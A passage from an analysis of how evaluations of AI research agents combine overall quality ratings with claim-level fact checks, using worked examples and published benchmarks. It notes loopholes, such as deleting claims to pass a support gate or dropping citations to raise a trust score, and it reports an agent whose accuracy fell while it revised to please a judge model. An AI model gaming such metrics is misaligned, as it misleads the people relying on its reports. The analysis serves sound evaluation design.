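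Wanner and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that flags an answer if any vital claim is wrong. It flagged 90% of the falsified single-answer responses, but also 45% of the originals. A rule like this would flag nearly every report that contains dozens of vital claims.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives a claim more weight the more of them mention it. This is inexpensive and needs no expert, but it measures how commonly models mention a claim, not how important the claim is. If only one model mentioned a large trial that contradicts six small ones, the claim about that trial would get the lowest weight, even though it should decide the conclusion.

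For *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues graded each claim from 1 to 5 by how central it was to the report's thesis, then used the grades to decide which claims experts should check. In their example allocation, three-quarters of the sample comes from the top two grades and none from the lowest. Within the sample, though, a failed claim of grade 2 lowers the score as much as one of grade 5.

### Whether experts agree on the weights

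No one seems to have published a measurement of how often two experts agree on the importance of a claim in a research report. GPT-4o assigned the "vital" labels in Wanner and colleagues' test, and the paper leaves open where numerical weights should come from. The closest evidence is about severity, and it isn't encouraging.

In Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues' study, experienced professional MQM annotators gave each translation error one of two severity levels, then marked the same translations again two months later. When an annotator marked an overlapping passage both times, the severity labels matched in about 58% of cases, as calculated from the published figures. Between different groups of annotators, they matched in about 47%. Roughly two-thirds of all errors were minor, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would match about 55% of the time.

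Language models don't do much better on finer scales. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two models graded the severity of errors in more than 60,000 answers on a nine-point scale. Their agreement was 0.37, where 1 would mean identical grades. Three human experts who reviewed a sample agreed closely on the type of each error (0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance), but classifying an error is a different task from grading its severity.

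*Autorubric* (2026) studies research reports, but the weights of its criteria were already fixed. Two models judged whether reports met criteria labelled core, supporting or nice-to-have. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.53 on core criteria, 0.57 on supporting ones and 0.48 on nice-to-have ones, so they were not noticeably more consistent on the most important criteria. For the top-ranked agent, agreement on core criteria was only 0.31.

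The choice of weights matters less when reports differ widely. The human translations in the 2021 study would have come first with or without the five-to-one ratio. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) recalculated its scores with four other sets of weights, and its main conclusions held. The order of the human and Claude translations into Russian depended on the weights because the two were close.

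Weights are also open to abuse if someone sets them after seeing which claims failed. Deloitte said that correcting its false citations didn't affect its findings, which amounts to giving those claims a weight of zero after the errors were found. Having two experts label the central claims before anyone checks them would prevent this and provide the missing figure for how well experts agree.

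## Ways to reach a single judgment

Someone who has both overall ratings and claim audits still has to decide which report to use, and the ratings and audits may favor different reports. Suppose three reports answer the same question and each makes 100 claims. An expert has rated each report out of 100 without seeing the audit.

| Report | Overall rating | Supported claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
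| A | 90 | 80 | 20, including one false central claim |
| B | 70 | 97 | 3, all minor |
| C | 60 | 100 | None |

No report is best on both measures, so choosing one means deciding how much each measure matters.

### The case for separate scores

One option is to publish both scores without a total. The best argument for this is that users need different things. A manager looking for ideas to discuss might want A, while a lawyer who will copy sentences into a court filing might want C. In a weighted average of the two scores, A comes first if the rating has more than 46% of the weight, B if it has between 23% and 46%, and C if it has less than 23%. Each report is right for some users, so a published total would steer others to the wrong one.

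Hwang and colleagues came to a similar view after finding that experts weighed the same qualities differently. They conclude that using the same evaluation for every user has limits, and they want future evaluations to account for the user's situation. In a follow-up, their experts reviewed 151 passages whose relevance they and the language model had judged differently. The experts insisted on their own answer for only about one in six passages. On questions they had written themselves, they mostly called the difference subjective instead of accepting that the model was right.

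An overall score can also hide a large difference that would matter to someone choosing between two systems. In *DEER*, Han and colleagues average seven scores, each out of 10. GPT-5.2, working without web search, averaged 5.89, and Claude Opus 4.5's research agent averaged 5.98. But on information integrity, which includes whether sources support the claims, GPT-5.2 scored 2.11 and the Claude agent scored 5.96. The averages were close because GPT-5.2 scored somewhat higher on all five measures that don't concern outside sources, such as analysis and structure.

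Some evaluations keep the scores apart from the start. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs its quality judge to ignore factual accuracy because a separate system checks it, and *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) scores comprehensiveness, factuality and presentation individually. This avoids counting the same error twice, but the quality score is no longer an overall rating, so a reader who sees only that score could badly overestimate a report.

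Publishing the scores separately is a good default, but a reader who has to choose between reports must still combine the scores, and may do so by looking only at the first column. That reader also needs a rule for combining them, even an informal one.

### Average, product and minimum

The table applies five rules to the three reports. The penalty rule deducts 25 points for a false central claim and 1 point for any other failed claim.

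| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of rating and support | 85 | 83.5 | 80 | A |
| Product of rating and support | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.60 | A |
| Minimum of rating and support | 80 | 70 | 60 | A |
| Gate at 95% support, then rating | Fails | 70 | 60 | B |
| Rating minus penalties | 46 | 67 | 60 | B |

Averaging assumes that a point of rating is always worth a point of support. A's rating is 20 points higher than B's and its support is 17 points lower, so A wins narrowly on average. If the rating had 45% of the weight instead of 50%, B would win by 84.9 to 84.5.

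Multiplying the quality rating by the support score treats equal percentage changes in either as equally important. A report with no support gets zero, however good it is otherwise, but A has 80% support, and its higher rating easily makes up for the shortfall. Squaring the support score before multiplying would give it more influence and put A last.

Ranking by lowest score isn't compensatory, but A still comes first. A's lowest score is its 80 for sourcing, while the lowest scores of B and C are their overall ratings, which are below 80. The ranking therefore compares A's sourcing with the general quality of the other two.

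All three rules assume that the two scales are comparable, usually without good reason. An expert may consider 70 a good rating, while 80% support means that one claim in five failed. Suppose the evaluators decide that 60% support is worthless and rescale the support scores so that 60% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100. The scores become 50, 92.5 and 100, and all three rules now choose B, although no verdict on any claim has changed.

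None of these rules takes account of A's false central claim. A would get the same scores if all 20 failures were missing footnotes. On the original scales, the audit also doesn't change the order given by the ratings alone under any of the three rules.

### Gates, caps and penalties

A gate gives no credit for exceeding the minimum, and its result depends heavily on where the minimum is set. If the minimum is 80% or lower, A wins; if it is from 81% to 97%, B wins; and if it is higher, C wins. Anyone who sets the minimum after seeing the scores can therefore choose the winner.

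A could also pass the 95% gate without any corrections. Deleting 16 of its minor unsupported claims would leave 80 of 84 claims supported, or 95.2%, but the false central claim would still be in the report. Adding safe claims would work too, but it would take 300 of them. An overly strict checker could also reject a sound report. If the checker wrongly failed one supported claim in 20, B's support would drop to about 92%, below the gate.

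A gate that checks only central claims is much harder to get around in this way. Report A would fail until someone corrected or removed the false claim, no matter how many minor claims were added or cut. The gate's weakness is that the result depends on which claims are listed as central.

A cap is a milder version of a gate. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system that a British fund manager uses to screen start-ups seeking investment. The software gathers evidence with a fixed set of searches, and a language model then reads the pitch and the evidence and scores six categories out of 100. Four are factual, such as market size. If no outside source backs one of these, the software caps its score at 78, 70 or 60, with lower caps for more mature companies. A second call to the model can then lower any score by up to 20 points but can't raise it.

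In our example, capping the score of any report with a false central claim at 65 would put A behind B but still ahead of C. A cap also depends on correct labels. When two reviewers checked the system's labels in 20 reports, they could not confirm outside backing for 6 of the 48 categories labelled as having it, and they found backing for 7 of the 32 labelled as having none.

The penalty rule is the only one in the table that distinguishes A's central error from a missing footnote. The 25-point penalty for a central error is arbitrary, but B wins with any penalty above 4 points. The result depends far more on whether the auditor labels the error central. If A's author persuaded the auditor that the false claim was not central, A's score would rise from 46 to 70 and A would win.

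Total penalties also grow with length. A report with 300 claims and the same 97% support as B would lose nine points instead of three, even if it gave the reader three times as much information. And if the expert had already noticed A's false claim and lowered the rating, subtracting 25 points would penalize A twice for the same error.

### Rating the report after the audit

Another approach, with no formula, is for the expert to read the report alongside the checker's audit results and then give an overall rating, much as translation raters do in Error Span Annotation. This lets the expert consider how the false claim affects A's argument. A's rating might fall from 90 to 40 if its conclusion depends on that claim, but only to 85 if the conclusion would stand without it.

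This method assumes that the expert can work out which conclusions depend on which claims, and won't simply count failures. A long list of harmless failures from a strict checker could make a good report look careless. Instead of a percentage, showing the expert each failed claim and the evidence against it should help. Judgments will also vary between experts, and nobody can recalculate them later with different weights.

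It would help if the expert also rated the report before seeing the audit. The difference between the two ratings would show how much the audit's findings mattered to someone who knew about them, which neither a blind rating nor an audit can show.

### How published evaluations combine scores

Averages are common but can mislead, as *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper presents an agent that writes reports on faults in telecom networks. A language model compared 987 of the agent's reports with engineers' analyses and gave each report five scores from 0 to 5.

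| Score | Average |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.94 |
| Relevance | 4.88 |
| Completeness | 4.37 |
| Technical depth | 3.83 |
| Accuracy | 2.63 |
| Overall (average of the five) | 4.13 |

An accuracy score of 3 means the report found the right area of the fault but may have proposed the wrong mechanism. Only 59.9% of reports scored at least 3. Javaji and colleagues acknowledge that the presentation scores dominate the overall score. A report with zero for accuracy and average marks for everything else would still get 3.6 overall, which is above the level they consider useful in practice.

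The overall score is less misleading for ranking these reports than for judging how good each one is. Almost all of them got nearly full marks for clarity, so clarity hardly affects the ranking. Accuracy varied the most and therefore has the most influence on the order.

*ASTRA* also shows that when an agent revises its work to satisfy a judge, some qualities can improve while others get worse. A second model scored each draft, mainly on completeness and on whether its details were tied to evidence, and the agent gathered more material wherever the scores were low. On the 674 faults that went through every round, completeness rose from 4.26 to 4.36. Technical depth fell from 4.36 to 3.83 as general explanation replaced error codes and settings, and accuracy fell from 2.72 to 2.63.

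In ScholarQA-CS2, the plain average of the four scores matched experts' preferences in 51.6% of pairs, slightly more than the 47.3% for coverage, the best single score. But the average's equal weights don't reflect what the experts valued, since relevance counts as much as citation precision.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, use a partial product to score Chinese legal research reports:

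final score = (coverage + legal authority) × trust

Coverage measures how well the report deals with the required issues. Legal authority ("support") measures how much law and how many cases the report cites. Trust is the average score of the citations, based on whether each source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it backs the point at hand. All three run from 0 to 1, so the final score can reach 2. The table shows four of the seven systems and one calculated case.

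| System | Coverage | Legal authority | Trust | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deli's research agent | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Qwen's research agent | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Farui, a legal assistant | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 with every citation deleted (calculated) | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

Farui had the most trustworthy citations but came last because its reports covered so little, which seems right. The last row shows a loophole. Li and colleagues set trust to 1 when a report has no citations and rely on the legal authority score to penalise the omission. That score is low for every system, so losing it lowers the overall score only slightly. GPT-5's reports would still beat three of the seven systems if they had no citations. A report with GPT-5's average coverage and legal authority but a trust score below 0.83 would even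 score higher without its citations.

The formula can also give a higher score for more citations even when they are less reliable. Giving one model tools to search for laws and cases increased its case citations from 4 to 146 across the 72 reports. Legal authority rose from 0.32 to 0.49, trust fell from 0.77 to 0.74, and the final score rose from 0.96 to 1.03. A lawyer who checks every citation might welcome the extra cases, but one who doesn't would be worse off.

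Multiplying two scores can block some tricks if evaluators choose the second score well. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested a small model that runs on a laptop and multiplied the share of cited claims that their sources support by the share of relevant papers that the report cites. Several methods of repairing weak citations raised the first share but lowered the second, and the product stayed near 0.19 for every version. Multiplying support by an overall rating doesn't give the same protection, because deleting A's 16 claims would raise its product from 0.72 to 0.86 unless the expert noticed the loss and lowered the rating.

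### Selective checking in CompareDR

*CompareDR*, from November 2026, is the most elaborate attempt so far to include claim checks in an overall judgment. Wu and colleagues collected reports by nine research agents on 40 questions and wrote 20 to 39 criteria for each question. Some criteria, such as whether a report states the assumptions behind a spending estimate, apply to one report at a time, and a language model scores them from 1 to 5. Others, such as which analysis contributes more to the answer, require comparing two reports. The model makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the reports.

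While scoring a criterion, the system's model can request a check on one specific passage, but only if the result could change the score. A second model looks first at the sources cited in that passage and searches for others if necessary. The first model then uses the findings to score that criterion. The check doesn't produce a separate score, so this is closer to rating after an audit than to averaging a rating with an audit.

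A weighted sum then combines the results, with 30% for responsiveness, 30% for evidence, 20% for insight and 20% for readability. OpenAI's agent came first with 83.08 and Meituan's LongCat second with 82.62. Moving five percentage points of weight from readability to insight would put LongCat first, with 83.33 to 83.17. Wu and several of the other researchers work at Meituan, but the published weights at least don't favour their employer.

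To test the totals, a reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports without seeing the model's judgments. The totals matched the reviewer's overall preference in 69 pairs. A language model that read both reports and chose one matched it in 67, so the more complicated procedure had no clear advantage.

Leaving out the findings of the claim checks did not change the number of pairs the totals matched, which stayed at 69. The checks did change individual scores. One found that a report had used a study from September 2024 although the question allowed only research from before May 2024, and the report's score on one criterion fell from 4 to 3. Another confirmed a technical explanation about monitoring software and raised a score from 4 to 5. The mismatched source on removing alcohol from wine also lowered a score by one point and turned a rival report's slight advantage on one criterion into a clear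 one.

One possible reason why such changes didn't affect the match with human preferences is the weighting. The average question has between two and three single-report evidence criteria, and the system averages them with the evidence comparisons before applying the 30% weight, so lowering one score from 4 to 3 takes only about 1.4 points off the report's total. A false claim that ruined the conclusion could lower the total by no more than that, unless it also affected other criteria.

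The totals also left little room for improvement. They got 11 pairs wrong, but the reviewer had called seven of those ties, so the totals picked the opposite winner in only four.

The reviewer may not have checked the sources either. One member of the project team made all 80 judgments, and the team did not record how long they took. Agreement was lowest on evidence, at 47 of the 80 pairs. If the reviewer judged evidence from the text alone, correct findings about the sources could have reduced agreement as easily as increased it. The checks also contained errors, such as scores lowered because a source would not open.

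### Whether a combined score should match preferences

Matching human preferences is the usual test of a combined score, but a poor test of whether the audit part works. In our example, an expert who hasn't seen the audit prefers A to B and B to C. The average, product and minimum reproduce that order. The gate and the penalty rule put A last, so they match the expert's order on only one of the three pairs. The test therefore favours rules under which the audit has no effect.

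If an audit is supposed to catch what raters miss, a good combined score should sometimes differ from their preferences. Suppose that in 10 of 80 pairs, the rater wrongly prefers a report because they believe a false claim in it. A combined score that ranked every pair correctly would match only 70 of the rater's preferences, while one that reproduced the rater's mistakes could match all 80.

Preferences are still useful for testing the parts of a score that readers can judge from the text, such as organisation. Hwang and colleagues recommend using preferences to compare whole systems, and testing the score for each quality by asking experts about that quality directly. A fairer test of a combined score would use the preferences of experts who had seen the audit.

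Researchers can also test a combined score by planting changes in reports. Wu and colleagues edited 40 reports to make a better, a worse and an equally good version of each, and people confirmed the results. The combined score detected 32 of the 40 better versions but only 19 of the 40 worse ones, even though the researchers had used the same reports to tune its threshold for a meaningful difference. The edits changed the analysis and presentation but kept the factual material, so the test doesn't show how a false central claim would affect the score.

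The most demanding test is whether the score predicts how decisions turn out. Tang and Carson compared their system's scores with the returns on 142 investments that were at least three years old. Without a cap or second review, a model's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with returns. Adding the cap left this almost unchanged, and adding the second review as well raised it to 0.45. Hindsight may explain part of these correlations, because the system's searches could find pages published after the investment, and successful companies leave more evidence online. The scores also concern start-ups rather than research reports, but the comparison shows that a sensible-sounding cap can make almost no difference to how well a score predicts results.

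### Repair effort

Another way to combine quality and accuracy is to estimate how long a competent person would need to check the report and make it fit for use. Missing topics, bad citations and muddled paragraphs can then all be compared by the time they take to fix.

Tang and Carson come close to measuring it. Two analysts used the system's reports on 20 new applications for investment, then both rated every claim with a citation. The sources fully supported 202 of the 240 claims, or 84.2%, but 14 of the 20 reports still needed correction. These figures are compatible because each report had about 12 claims with citations. If failures were spread at random, 87% of the reports would contain at least one claim without full support.

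The analysts made 29 corrections. They qualified 12 overstated or partly supported claims, removed or replaced 8 unsupported ones, added 6 important issues that the reports had left out, and repaired 3 citations. A claim audit would not have revealed the 6 omissions.

| Task | Minutes per report |
|---|---|
| Reading the report | 4.6 |
| Verifying sources | 7.0 |
| Correcting errors | 2.4 |
| Completing the assessment | 4.8 |
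| Total with the report | 18.9 |
| Doing the assessment without the report | 44.7 |

Verifying took about three times as long as correcting. A report that makes checking easy, for example by citing the exact page, could therefore save more time than one with slightly fewer errors. Although most of these reports needed correction, the last two rows show that using them still saved more than half of the analysts' time.

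The study was small, and both analysts work with the fund manager that owns part of the system. The manual and assisted times for each application came from different people. Tang and Carson did not compare the quality of the assessments, so some of the time saved could have come from less careful work.

If we assume that reports A, B and C take equally long to check, we can compare only their repair times. The analysts took about 100 seconds on average to make each correction. At that rate, A's 19 minor failures would take 32 minutes to fix and B's three would take 5. Suppose it would also take an hour to rework A's conclusion, 45 minutes to fill the gaps in B and two hours to make C useful. The totals would be 92 minutes for A, 50 for B and 120 for C, so B would rank first. If A's conclusion needed only ten minutes' work, A would rank first instead. The ranking depends on what is wrong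 with each report rather than on weights chosen beforehand.

Repair effort has a serious weakness as a measure, because it misses errors that nobody finds. It also understates errors that are dangerous but easy to fix, such as a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose. The measure works only after a proper check of the central claims, and it shouldn't replace a pass/fail test of those claims.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* concludes that research agents are unreliable at revising their reports over several turns, so users cannot count on the agent to make the repairs. Detailed feedback may help. When Li and colleagues gave a model a full list of problems with its citations, its trust score rose from 0.74 to 0.89, compared with 0.81 when the list covered only whether the sources existed. But the legal authority score fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so some of the improvement probably came from removing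 sources rather than using them correctly.

### A procedure for low and high stakes

When a mistake would do little harm, as when someone wants an overview of a topic or ideas for a meeting, the overall rating is a reasonable way to choose between reports, because a full audit would take more time than the decision justifies. The reader should then open the sources for the three to five claims they expect to repeat or rely on. This would probably expose the false central claim in report A. The reader could correct it and keep the report if the rest still made sense, or switch to report B.

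When a report will determine a medical treatment, a court filing or a large purchase, the order of the steps matters more:

1. Before anyone checks the report, two people who know the field separately list its central claims and the points that a good answer must include. They settle their differences and fix the list.
2. A checker tests every central claim against its cited source and against independent evidence, since the source may be wrong. A language model can do a first pass, but a person should confirm each verdict on a central claim.
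3. The checker also tests a random sample of the other claims. If 30 out of 30 pass, the failure rate among the rest is probably below 10%. If several fail, the checker should go through all of them.
4. The report can't be used while any central claim is false or unsettled, or any essential point is missing. No rating can make up for this. Someone can correct the report and submit it again.
5. An expert reads each report that passes, with the individual findings at hand, and decides whether it is usable as it is, usable after specific corrections, or not usable. If several are usable, the expert chooses the most useful one and gives reasons.
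6. The record keeps the expert's decision, the support rate, the results for the central claims and the estimated repair time as separate entries, so that someone with different needs can reach a different decision.

If all three reports cover every essential point, A fails at the fourth step, while B and C pass. The expert would probably choose B, because it is more useful than C and its three failures are minor. If A's author corrects the central claim and the conclusion still holds, the expert could choose A instead. The corrected report would need a new rating, because the expert gave the original 90 to a version that included the false claim.
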